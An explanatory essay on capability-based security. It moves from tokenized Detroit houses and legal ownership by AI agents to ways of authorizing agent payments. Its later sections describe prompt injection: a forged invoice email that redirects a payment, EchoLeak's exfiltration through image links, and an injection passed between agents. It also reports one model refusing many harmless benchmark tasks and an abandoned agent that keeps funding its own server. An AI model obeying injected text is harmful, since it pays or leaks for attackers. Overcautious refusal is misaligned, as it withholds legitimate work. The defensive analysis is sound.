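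Governments had already run into the same difficulty when they surveyed informal settlements and set up registries backed by the formal legal system. The registries recorded who owned each plot but not the local arrangements that determined what an owner could do. People ignored the registries and went on trading property in their usual way, and the records soon became useless. De Soto's program in Peru identified the local rules first, and in four years it helped a quarter of a million people formalize their assets.

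### Substitutes for a sheriff

Title insurance would protect the bank, but an insurer needs a great deal of capital before it can sell its first policy. Miller and Stiegler proposed ratings instead, modeled on the agencies that estimate how likely a company is to repay its bonds. A rater would track how often each village had honored transfers of title. A village that let Bob stay would then find it harder to borrow, so it would have a reason to evict him as long as

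value of future credit to the village > cost to the village of evicting Bob.

This condition is most likely to fail when the bank most needs it, for example when a drought makes half the village default at once. A good record from small loans in good years is little evidence of what would happen then. The penalty also falls on the wrong people, since Bob keeps the house while his neighbors pay more for credit. Miller and Stiegler themselves thought ratings were far too weak to make the neighbors believe an outsider over Bob.

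To persuade the neighbors, Miller and Stiegler borrowed Szabo's idea of a video contract. When Sam takes out the loan, the lender films him explaining what he is giving up and stores the film with the title. The neighbors can then watch Sam instead of reading a legal document or trusting cryptography. This works only if people are generally confident that the video isn't fake. That was a fair assumption in 2003, but in 2024 fraudsters used fake video of colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. A time stamp, which they suggest, could show that the film existed before Sam died, but a dishonest lender could have faked it while he was alive. Sam could sign in front of his neighbors, but then the real evidence would be their memory, not the video.

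Sam's loan could also be a split contract, like AMIX's agreements, with a program to collect the installments and a text or video describing Sam's rights under the village's rules. But if the arbiter decides that Bob must leave, somebody still has to remove him. Courts in most countries will enforce many arbitration awards, but using the courts means relying on the governments that Miller and Stiegler hoped to do without.

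They also wanted to protect the record from corrupt staff and from governments that might put pressure on a contract host. Their solution was to run the contract on, say, seven hosts in different jurisdictions and accept an outcome only if five agree. Suppose each host has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are corrupt, which is enough to force through a false outcome, is

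21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about one in 5,700. Blocking an honest outcome takes only three corrupt hosts, and the chance of that is about 2.6%. So a quorum makes theft very unlikely but leaves some risk of deadlock. It also protects only the record. All seven hosts may agree that the bank owns Bob's house, but the house is in one jurisdiction, and the police there obey the local judge.

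### Locks, cars and meters

Devices can enforce some rights directly. Szabo's example was a car bought on credit, with a lock that admits the owner and a back door for the lender that opens only if the owner falls behind. Written as capabilities, the two keys could look like this:

```
 1  const makeKeys = (engine, loan) => {
 2    const borrower = def({
 3      start: () => {
 4        if (loan.isOverdue()) { throw new Error("overdue"); }
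 5        engine.start();
 6      }
 7    });
 8    const lender = def({
 9      start: () => {
10        if (!loan.isOverdue()) { throw new Error("not overdue"); }
11        engine.start();
12      }
13    });
14    return [borrower, lender];
15  };
```

Only one key works at a time. After the last payment the loan can no longer be overdue, so the lender's key stops working permanently. The program checks the loan only when somebody starts the car, because cutting the engine at 75 miles an hour could kill the driver.

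American lenders have used a cruder version for years. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million cars had devices that let lenders prevent the cars from starting. Some borrowers said the devices had shut off cars that were moving or idling. In 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, disabled more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership had closed his account, but he used a colleague's, which could disable every car. With a separate capability for each car, the dealership could have given each employee only the capabilities they needed.

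A connected lock might keep Bob out when he returns from the market, but it can't remove him while he is at home. He can also drill out the lock. A vending machine is safe because breaking into it costs more than the coins inside are worth, but few locks would cost more to break than a house is worth. Most American states also forbid a landlord to lock out a residential tenant without a court order, and using a program to do it would be no defense.

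Once installed, a prepayment electricity meter works without the customer's cooperation, because it cuts off the supply when the credit runs out. But installing it may require either cooperation or force. In 2023, The Times of London found that contractors for British Gas were breaking into the homes of vulnerable customers to fit prepayment meters, and the energy regulator had suppliers suspend forced installations.

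### The oracle problem

The car's program also depends on somebody keeping the loan record up to date. If a borrower pays in cash and the lender's collector pockets it, `isOverdue` will return true and the car won't start. Code receives information about the outside world only through messages. An oracle is a party that reports outside facts to a contract, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of making sure those reports are true.

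The mint mostly avoids this problem because its own record that a purse holds $10 makes that true. Miller and Stiegler observe that the title listing for a purely electronic asset is the reality of ownership. But a report that a house is empty, or that its roof is sound, can be false however carefully the contract stores it.

Capabilities help with part of this. A contract can give a surveyor the only reference that lets anyone report on the roof, so nobody else can forge the report. But the surveyor can still be careless or corrupt. Asking seven surveyors and requiring five to agree helps only if they make their mistakes independently. If all seven rely on the owner's photographs, one convincing fake will fool them all. And if each surveyor would risk a reputation worth R, bribing five of them costs roughly 5R, so the arrangement is unsafe for a contract worth much more than 5R.

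### Putting land on a ledger

Sweden's land authority, Lantmäteriet, began testing a blockchain for property sales in 2016 with the software company ChromaWay and other partners. The buyer, seller, banks and real estate agent would all follow the sale on a shared ledger instead of sending each other paper. The partners demonstrated a sale in 2018, but the law did not accept electronic signatures on a contract for land, and the trial did not replace the existing registry. Swedes already trusted that registry, so the new system mainly offered faster paperwork rather than stronger rights. The republic of Georgia went further and published digital fingerprints of more than a million title records on a blockchain. Anyone can use the fingerprints to detect later tampering, but not to check that the original records were correct.

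Sellers of house tokens usually work around the registry by putting the house in a company and selling tokens that represent shares of that company. The law already lets companies own houses and shareholders sell their shares, so this legal wrapper gives token holders rights they can enforce in court. According to Mogul, a rival property platform, RealT first used interests in a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) and later shares in a Delaware corporation. Holders in an early offering could vote on some matters, but a manager had day-to-day control of the property.

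BridgeDetroit's *The real estate scheme gobbling up Detroit* describes a RealT house with 1,320 tokens. RealT estimated the rental income at $509.50 a month, or about 39 cents a token. At RealT's advertised return of 9.13% a year, each token would have cost about $51. Mailing checks for such small sums would be impractical, so the ability to pay them out is a real advantage of putting the shares on a ledger.

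The market for such tokens is still small. RealOpen's *Lofty Review* puts the property tokenized by Lofty, a competitor of RealT, at roughly $99 million across more than 150 listings in April 2026, and describes Lofty as now essentially the whole market open to ordinary American investors. RealOpen itself helps people buy whole houses with cryptocurrency. The tokens also trade infrequently. According to Mogul's summary of a study by Laurens Swinkels, monthly turnover fell from about 15% of the tokens to about 5% for 58 RealT properties tokenized between 2019 and 2021.

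### Detroit's tokenized houses

RealT raised about $140 million, most of it for houses in Detroit. In July 2023 it began selling tokens in a group of 39 homes on the city's east side. Outlier Media's *Crypto real estate company RealT collected millions from investors for Detroit properties* (2025) reports that investors had bought every token by March 2024, for more than $2.72 million. RealT had agreed to pay the seller $1.1 million, or about $28,000 a house, while investors paid about $70,000 a house.

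The sale had still not closed in July 2025. The seller's company held the deeds, paid the taxes and received the city's fines. RealT blamed the seller for missing documents and said it had paid 80% of the price, which the seller disputed. RealT's property managers had already taken over the houses. One tenant, Chiona White, had no formal lease, and she and her father had spent $5,000 on repairs. In June, a company that had never shown her proof that it owned her home sent her a notice to leave.

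Outlier Media also checked the 25 properties that RealT had offered in January 2025 and found deeds in RealT's name for only three. RealT attributed this to problems with the titles. Fourteen of the 25 appeared to be vacant, although RealT had described 24 as occupied.

The ledger showed none of this, because each step between an investor and a house depended on a different record:

| Claim | Who could confirm it | What happened |
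|---|---|---|
| The investor holds the token | The blockchain | It recorded holdings and transfers |
| The token is a share in a company | The company and its legal documents | RealT's offering documents said so |
| The company owns the house | The county's register of deeds | The seller still owned 39 of the houses |
| The house earns rent | Tenants and property managers | Many tenants lived in unsafe homes, and some houses were empty |

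In July 2025 Detroit sued Real Token, its founders Remy and Jean-Marc Jacobson, and 165 affiliated companies for public nuisance at more than 400 properties (City of Detroit, 2025). The suit did not allege fraud on behalf of token buyers. Lipton (2025), in *Detroit's Case Against Real Token*, explains that the city used ordinary housing law, which defines an owner as anyone with a legal or equitable interest in a building or legal responsibility for maintaining it. The city also sought to hold the Jacobsons personally liable, which Michigan law allows when a company's officers intentionally maintain a public nuisance.

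On July 22, Judge Annette Berry ordered the defendants to secure vacant properties within 30 days and repair occupied ones within 90. The defendants could not collect rent or evict tenants from a property until it had a certificate of compliance, and tenants were to pay their rent into an escrow account. Unlike a smart contract's escrow, this account was under the city's supervision, and its money could be spent only on repairs. In September she made the terms part of a longer-lasting injunction.

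In February 2026 RealT told investors that "the model no longer works" and suspended their weekly payments, according to Outlier Media's *The model no longer works* (2026). Its lawyer blamed the city and said the limits on rent and evictions had forced the company to cut staff. RealT hoped to raise money by selling houses, but the city had filed hundreds of notices in the county's records warning that the properties were part of a lawsuit, and any buyer would inherit the liability. Holders could still transfer RealT's tokens without these notices appearing on the blockchain.

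On April 22, the judge approved an agreement to put a special fiduciary, Charles Bullock, in charge of about 700 properties. Outlier Media's *Crypto real estate company cedes control of portfolio to third party* (2026) reports that Bullock could repair, sell or demolish them and that, according to the city, only he could evict tenants. The escrow account held a little less than $640,000, or about $900 a property. Law360's *Detroit Judge Orders RealToken Tenant Out Of Unsafe Home* reports a structural engineer's estimate that rehabilitating one duplex linked to RealT would cost about $200,000.

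In July 2026 RealT announced that it would liquidate. RealOpen's *RealT Review* (2026) calculates that the escrow account holds roughly $45 per investor, but the court had reserved that money for repairs. French investors are pursuing a class action and have filed a criminal complaint in Paris.

A quorum of contract hosts would not have helped these investors, because nobody had tampered with the token ledger. Ratings might have helped, because the deeds were public and a rater could have compared them with the list of tokens and warned buyers before the last token sold. Reporters eventually made that comparison, but the third-party site that tracked RealT's token sales did not track the deeds.

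### When an AI agent holds the right

Suppose Fred's LLC runs an AI agent and gives it a purse containing $100,000. The agent buys all 1,320 tokens in a house and hires Carol to fix the roof. The agent is the holder in the capability system because it has the references, but it can't legally own anything. Only persons can own property, and the law counts companies as persons but not programs. The tokens and the money in the purse therefore belong to Fred's company.

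If Carol doesn't get paid, she has to sue the company. It doesn't matter that no human approved the job, because nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows programs to form contracts without human review. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

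The company can also sue Bob for the money if he sold its agent tokens in a house whose deed never transferred. But a court may need to know what the buyer believed, for instance to decide whether it acted in good faith. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar question in 2020, after a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, because the program did only what it was programmed to do. That test is much harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developers may not be able to predict or explain a particular purchase.

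If the house is unsafe, the city can start by suing the company that holds the deed. Fred's own LLC holds only tokens, and whether they give it an "equitable interest" in the building would depend on the wrapper. Fred himself would normally risk only what he had put into the LLC. But if he knew about the danger and had his companies leave the house as it was, a Michigan court could hold him personally liable, as Detroit asked a court to do with the Jacobsons.

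Suppose Fred dissolves his LLC and forgets about the agent. He is supposed to collect the company's assets, pay its creditors and keep whatever is left. If he overlooks the purse, the references in the agent's memory still work, and the agent can keep paying for its own server. Carol may ask a court to appoint a receiver, who could demand that the issuer freeze the purse. In England, anything a company still owns when it ceases to exist generally passes to the Crown. Either way, the purse has a legal owner, who may not know it exists, and a new trader who deals with the agent may have nobody to sue.

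The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing American law might already let an agent manage without someone like Fred. A person would set up an LLC, write an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Some states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, though two such companies might get around this by owning each other. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, warned in 2018 that such companies would attract criminals, because nobody can imprison a program.

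Legislators have mostly opposed legal personality for AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament did ask the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because this could let manufacturers escape liability, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying it to them. But Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue, because these rights would give them a stake in peaceful cooperation with people.

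Legal personality would let Carol sue the agent, but it wouldn't give the agent any money to pay her. All 165 of RealT's affiliated companies could be sued in their own names, yet Detroit still sued the founders. An AI agent with legal personality would need capital or insurance that it couldn't spend or transfer, and someone outside the agent would have to check that the capital or insurance remained in place.

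## Does the model suit the authorization of AI agents?

Fred's company owes Carol $4,000 for the roof. Fred asks the agent to find her invoice in the company's mailbox and pay it, and he connects it to the company's bank with his own login. That login can send any amount in the account to anyone. Mallory has also written to the mailbox. Mallory's email looks like a note from Carol's office and says that her bank has changed, so her invoice must now be paid to account 999. The agent's language model reads both emails and calls the payment tool:

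```
pay({ to: "999", amount: 4000 })
```

The bank confirms that the login is Fred's and pays Mallory. This attack is a prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in its source material for instructions. The agent is also a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it combines a name from Mallory with authority from Fred.

Hardy's remedy only partly suits AI agents, because it relied on the compiler's fixed code to use each reference for the right purpose. A language model decides what to do from all the text it is given, including Mallory's. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. Databases can keep commands separate from data, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. The article therefore advises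 limiting the damage with ordinary code. It also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent that had read Mallory's email could not pay anyone, including Carol.

A wrapper is less drastic. Suppose the company's money is in a purse and Fred has a reference to Carol's purse from an earlier job:

```
 1  const makePayer = (purse, payee, limit) => {
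 2    let left = limit;
 3    return def({
 4      pay: (amount) => {
 5        left = Nat(left - Nat(amount));
 6        const payment = purse ! makePurse();
 7        return (payment ! deposit(amount, purse)).then(
 8          () => payee ! deposit(amount, payment));
 9      }
10    });
11  };
12  const payCarol = makePayer(purse, carolsPurse, 4000);
```

Fred gives the agent `payCarol` and keeps the purse. Mallory's account number is now useless, since `pay` has no argument for a destination. Mallory can still persuade the agent to pay Carol before she has finished, but Fred can lose at most $4,000, and the money goes to somebody he can find. This works only because Fred got Carol's purse from a reliable source. If the agent had to look for it in the mailbox, Mallory could supply a different one. Capabilities are therefore suited to limiting what a fooled agent can do, but they don't keep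 it from being fooled.

### Exposing a tool is not authorizing a use

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that shows the model a list of tools and runs the ones it picks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits specific versions of the public code for three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The audit looked for a check that would run between the model's request and the tool's action, examine the actual argument values, and block the call if anything went wrong.

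All three audited frameworks let developers choose which tools the model can use, a practice the audit calls "capability gating". By default, none checked the values in each call. They could reject an account number in the wrong format but would accept a valid number belonging to a thief. Developers can add a check, and a Stripe customer can also restrict the key that the toolkit uses.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic used a simulated payment system and gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same request. ScopeGate compares each argument with a list of allowed values, enforces a limit on amounts, and requires a label on certain requests so that repeating one can't cause a second payment. It refuses any call that its rules don't cover.

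ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized requests from an attacking model that learned from ScopeGate's refusals over 40 rounds. It also allowed all ten legitimate control requests. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", an error similar to those that `Nat` catches in the mint. These tests are small, and the same person wrote the checker and the prepared attacks. The finding about the frameworks is more reliable because anyone can read the code, but it covers only the defaults of three products.

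A companion benchmark suggests how often the missing check would matter. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The attacks presented the harmful step as part of the user's task, as Mallory's email does. The trials used one author's set of attacks in a sandbox and counted attempts, so they don't measure how often thieves succeed.

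### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. A planning model sees Fred's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A second, quarantined model reads the emails but can't call any tools. For Fred's request, the plan might be:

```
1  email   = find_email("invoice from Carol")
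2  invoice = ask_quarantined("amount and account?", email)
3  pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

Mallory's email can't add a fourth line, because the planning model never reads it. But if line 1 finds Mallory's email, line 3 will still pay account 999. CaMeL therefore runs the plan in an interpreter that tags each value with its source and who may read it. The tags follow the data through every calculation. A policy for `pay` can require the account number to come from Fred's address book, and the interpreter will then stop line 3.

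CaMeL's developers reported that agents completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, compared with 84% without CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested newer models on a version that divides each job among several agents. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement:

| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL in each agent |
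|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. The protection lowered the two strongest models' scores by less, but still by 13 to 16 percentage points. It gave GPT-5.5 no benefit that this test could measure. GPT-5.5 may still be unsafe, since Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public contest in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested.

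Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can read a file, discover that it needs another tool, and use it, whereas CaMeL's agent can follow only the paths its planner anticipated. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off all policies on data, so their results show what the separation achieves without the tags, but not what a strict policy would block or how many tasks would fail because of it.

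The few attacks that got through exploited how agents communicate. In one demonstration, the user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email everything to an outsider. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted, but then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the email, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5's score fell by another seven points.

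### Letting a compiler check the agent's code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that tracks what code can do instead of where data came from. The agent writes its actions as programs in Scala 3, which Odersky designed. Files and network connections are references in the object-capability sense, and the compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function could use.

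This allows an agent to work with a secret that it can't reveal. In simplified form:

```
1  val login = readClassified("bank-login.txt")
2  login.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
3  login.map(text => web.send(text))    // rejected
```

The login arrives in a sealed wrapper called `Classified`. Its `map` method applies a function to the contents and seals the result, but it accepts only functions that use no capabilities. The function on line 3 uses `web`, so the compiler rejects the program before it runs. If the agent prints a sealed value, its user sees the contents, but the agent's model receives asterisks. To summarize a secret document, the agent can send it to a separate trusted model, whose answer is also sealed.

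The compiler also limits how long a capability lasts. An agent can request access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would carry the reference out of that block. Alice had to remember to call `disable` on the gate, but here access ends automatically when the block does.

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected instructions, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to get the secrets directly. With the secrets sealed, neither of the two models leaked anything in 131 trials. Without sealing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The lack of leaks with sealing mostly confirms that the compiler works as designed, because the agent's model never receives the plain text. Less predictably, sealing didn't interfere with the work. Sonnet completed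 99% of the ordinary tasks with sealed secrets and 83% without, and MiniMax completed 90% and 88%.

Having agents write Scala did little harm to their ordinary work. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with normal tool calls. On a set of real software repairs, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it. On AgentDojo, TACIT and CaMeL were tested with the same two models, and each let through one attack in 1,926. Their task scores differed widely in some cases, although Odersky and colleagues call them comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

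A user of TACIT has to trust the compiler, the trusted model and about 1,000 lines of library code. The compiler doesn't check programs that the agent starts outside Scala, and an agent could still signal a secret through timing. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same type system to programs with gaps that a model fills in. The code that fills a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program.

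### Handing an agent its references one by one

Endo, an open-source project that develops Hardened JavaScript, applies the model most directly. Its Familiar project gives an agent individual references instead of a user's whole account. Kris Kowal, its technical lead, describes such an agent in *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, a plan posted on GitHub. The agent starts in its own isolated worker with few powers. It can exchange messages with the user, ask for capabilities, save the ones it receives under names it chooses, and ask to run code.

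The names matter because a language model produces only text, and text can't contain an object reference. The program around the model keeps the references and looks up the names the model uses. If Mallory's email tells the agent to pay "999" and the agent has no reference saved under that name, the lookup fails. Mallory can only get the agent to misuse something Fred has already given it.

In a Hacker News discussion started by zmanian, Kowal advised designers to assume that all agents in a network share every capability that any of them receives. Under that assumption, Fred can only make references revocable and choose which agents he introduces to each other.

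### Tokens that travel between companies

References like these need a common runtime or protocol on both sides. Companies that share neither can use signed tokens. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict further without asking the issuer. It uses HMAC, a function that makes a fingerprint of a message with a secret key. Fred's bank, which has the key k, might compute

s₀ = HMAC(k, "Fred's account")

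s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "pay only Carol")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most $4,000").

The agent receives the three texts and s₂. It can attenuate the token, making a weaker one for a helper, by computing HMAC(s₂, "before Friday"), and the bank can check the result by repeating the whole chain. The helper can't remove the deadline, because that would require working backwards to s₂. *CAPMAS* (2026) translates the user's request into an initial set of permissions, then uses macaroons to pass shrinking permissions among many agents. If the translation grants too much permission, the cryptography will enforce limits that are too loose.

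Only someone who has the issuer's secret key can check a macaroon. Biscuit, a similar format, uses public-key signatures, so another company can check a token without learning the issuer's secret. *AIP* (2026) adds identities to Biscuit tokens and can cap the length of a chain of delegations. UCAN, a third format, addresses each delegation to a particular public key, so a thief who copies the token also needs the matching private key to use it.

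A bare macaroon, like the secret numbers in E's network protocol, works for anyone who copies it, so developers should keep it out of the model's input. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the model to send the macaroon to Mallory.

### Which designs only borrow the name?

Two more recent systems call their permissions capabilities. In *ToolFence* (2026), an isolated model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted material, then writes a single-use permission that fixes the exact value of each sensitive argument. *AgentCap* (2026) puts a gateway in front of the tools to verify a capability for each call and check where the call's arguments came from. It also keeps a trust record for each agent and can revoke an agent's capabilities after suspicious behavior.

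| Design | What it calls a capability | An object capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A reference to a running object | Yes |
| TACIT | A reference that the compiler tracks | Yes, with added types |
| Macaroons, Biscuit, UCAN | A signed, restrictable token | No, but a close relative made of data |
| AgentCap | A permission that a gateway verifies | Only in part, since the agent's record also counts |
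| ToolFence | A tool with fixed argument values | No, a one-use policy rule |
| CaMeL | A tag on a piece of data | No, a label for tracking information |
| The audited frameworks | A tool on the model's menu | No |

The other designs are not worse for borrowing the names. CaMeL's tags can catch an account number that came from the wrong email, which a bare reference to a payment tool cannot do. ScopeGate's list of approved accounts is an access control list, and it would have stopped Mallory as surely as `payCarol` would have. But the capability version lets Fred, or an agent acting for him, create a narrower permission on the spot without editing a central list.

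### When every step was allowed

Suppose the agent holds five wrappers like `payCarol`, one for each roofer in town, and Fred asks it to hire the best. Mallory posts fake reviews that lead the agent to hire Mallory's cousin, one of the five. Every call the agent made was within its authority. CaMeL allows this too, because untrusted data may still determine which of the planned branches a program takes. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers from their guarantee.

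This limits every form of access control, so it isn't a reason to prefer a different form, but it means Fred should choose permissions by imagining the worst use of each. For instance, he might put the $4,000 in escrow until a surveyor has seen the roof, instead of relying on the agent's judgment of roofers.

A harder problem is that permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and put the material in the web address of an image. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, sending the material to the attacker. Reading files and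 displaying images were both ordinary features. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in mathematical form, using "capability" to mean an ability. Let r be reading private files, w loading any web address, and f leaking a file. If cl(A) is everything that an agent starting with the abilities A can eventually do, then

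cl({r}) = {r}, cl({w}) = {w}, but cl({r, w}) = {r, w, f}.

Two agents that each pass a safety check alone can fail it together. Spera illustrates this with a deliberately minimal example and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of the phenomenon. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. This figure measures how often agents combine abilities, but not how often doing so causes harm.

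Capability designers have a partial reply. Miller's rules about references apply to the whole network of connected objects, so an analyst who follows them never certifies one agent by itself. Kowal's advice to assume that agents share everything amounts to computing cl for all their abilities together. This computation is fast, but it finds only the combinations that somebody has listed. The other reply is to keep dangerous pairs of abilities apart, as TACIT does when it denies network access to any function that reads a secret. But an agent that answers Fred's mail has to both read private messages and send replies, so Fred can at best limit who receives the replies.

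### Vague tasks and tired users

Least authority assumes that somebody knows what a task requires. If Fred says "sort out the roof", the agent might need a surveyor, a building permit or the insurance policy, and it won't know which until it has started. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, add that the answer depends on how the agent decides to do the job. An agent might analyze confidential records on its own computer or send them to an outside service. The second plan really does need permission to disclose the records, but the task doesn't. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to look first for a plan π that is good enough and satisfies

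A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G the set already granted. If no such plan exists, the agent should ask for a specific addition. They also suggest granting a little access for exploration before granting what the chosen plan needs. Familiar's agent, which can request capabilities as it works, suits this approach better than CaMeL's, which has to plan before it looks.

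However, Fred has to answer the requests, and Odersky and colleagues note that people tire of confirmations and tend to ignore them. In Kowal's plan, the user also sees requests to run code that the model has written, which few users could judge. If Fred approves every request, the agent still accumulates references until it has his full authority.

The capability tradition's best answer is to let people grant authority through choices they already make, as with the shell command "cat < foo.txt". If Fred picks Carol from his address book and enters $4,000, his software can create `payCarol` without asking him anything else. This works for choices Fred makes himself, but it helps less with the dozens of small choices he uses an agent to avoid. Zhou and Zhang propose having one approval cover all the calls that carry out a decision and interrupting the user only for something new, but they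 list this as an open problem.

### Taking authority back and assigning blame

Shared limits are a good test of the designs. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants to buy one item. The main agent delegates to two helpers and permits each to buy one, so they buy two. Tokens that an agent restricts without contacting the issuer are prone to this mistake, because neither helper's copy records what the other has spent. A shared object avoids it. If both helpers hold the same `payCarol`, they also share its `left` variable, and since the object handles one message per turn, they can't both spend the last dollar. However, somebody has to keep that object running and reachable.

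Revoking a capability doesn't show whether an earlier request succeeded. If a payment request times out and Fred then disables `payCarol`, he has prevented a second attempt but still doesn't know whether the first one went through. He has to ask the issuer, and until he finds out, he should record the money as possibly spent.

Critics have long objected that capabilities also make it hard to assign responsibility. Suppose Carol's company gives Fred's agent a reference to its booking system, and Fred's agent passes the reference to Bob's agent. If false bookings then fill the calendar, the company can't tell which agent made them, and disabling the reference would cut off both. Miller, Jed Donnelley and Alan Karp answered this objection in 2007 with a protocol called Horton.

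In Horton, each party has an identity made of a sealer that anyone can use and an unsealer that it keeps to itself. Wrappers at both ends of a reference handle introductions automatically:

1. Fred's agent sends Bob's agent a message containing its reference to the booking system.
2. The wrapper on Fred's side asks Carol's side to create access for Bob.
3. Carol's side makes a new wrapper labeled with Bob's identity and seals it in a box that only Bob can open.
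4. The box travels through Fred's agent to Bob's, which opens it and from then on uses its own wrapper.

Carol's company can now log each request under the right name and disable Bob's access without affecting Fred's. Fred's agent can't frame Bob, because it can't open the box. The booking system's own code doesn't have to change.

Horton identifies whoever holds an unsealer, but a court may not be able to find that holder. If Bob's agent forwards requests for Mallory, Horton will log them as Bob's. That is probably right if Bob chose to forward them, but less helpful if an email containing injected instructions tricked his agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that investigators also need to know which agent wrote each message and which tool's output each decision relied on, neither of which Horton records.

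### How far the deployed standards go

The most widely used standard for connecting models to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its authorization rules build on OAuth, a system that lets one website use an account on another. Since 2025, the rules have required a tool server to reject tokens issued for a different server, which prevents one kind of confused deputy. But Zhou and Zhang find that MCP and Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, standardize only how to identify who is connecting and how to grant broad categories of permission. Both leave it to other software to limit a payment to a particular payee or amount.

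The research that Zhou and Zhang survey covers nearly every part of the problem, but separately. Some systems write policies, while others pass permissions along, check calls or follow data. Zhou and Zhang see the main difficulty as keeping a restriction intact as it moves from one part to the next. A user may approve sending one summary to one recipient, and the system may record that correctly but then issue a token that allows sending any mail. The mail server can check this token correctly and still deliver the summary to a stranger. Similarly, a bank that receives only "may make payments" from Fred's agent has no reason to refuse a payment to account 999.

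## Do AI agents trade under anything like these rules?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) would give Fred's bank a reason to refuse the payment to account 999. Under AP2, a user signs a mandate that records what an agent may buy and how much it may spend. The companies handling a purchase check the purchase against the mandate. The other leading design, x402, gives the agent money of its own and lets it pay for each web request. Neither is an object-capability system, though both can give an agent much less power than a bank login would.

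### Buying shingles with a mandate

Suppose Fred wants a load of shingles once the price falls below $600. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy them while he is away:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One describes the goods, and the other sets the budget and the card. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in Fred's wallet app, shows him the terms, and he signs. AP2 forbids a language model to run this part.
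3. When the price falls, the merchant signs an exact order. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate with its private key, tied to that order by a hash.
4. The company that stores Fred's card compares the payment mandate with his limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant compares the order with Fred's terms. Its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this order and charges the card.

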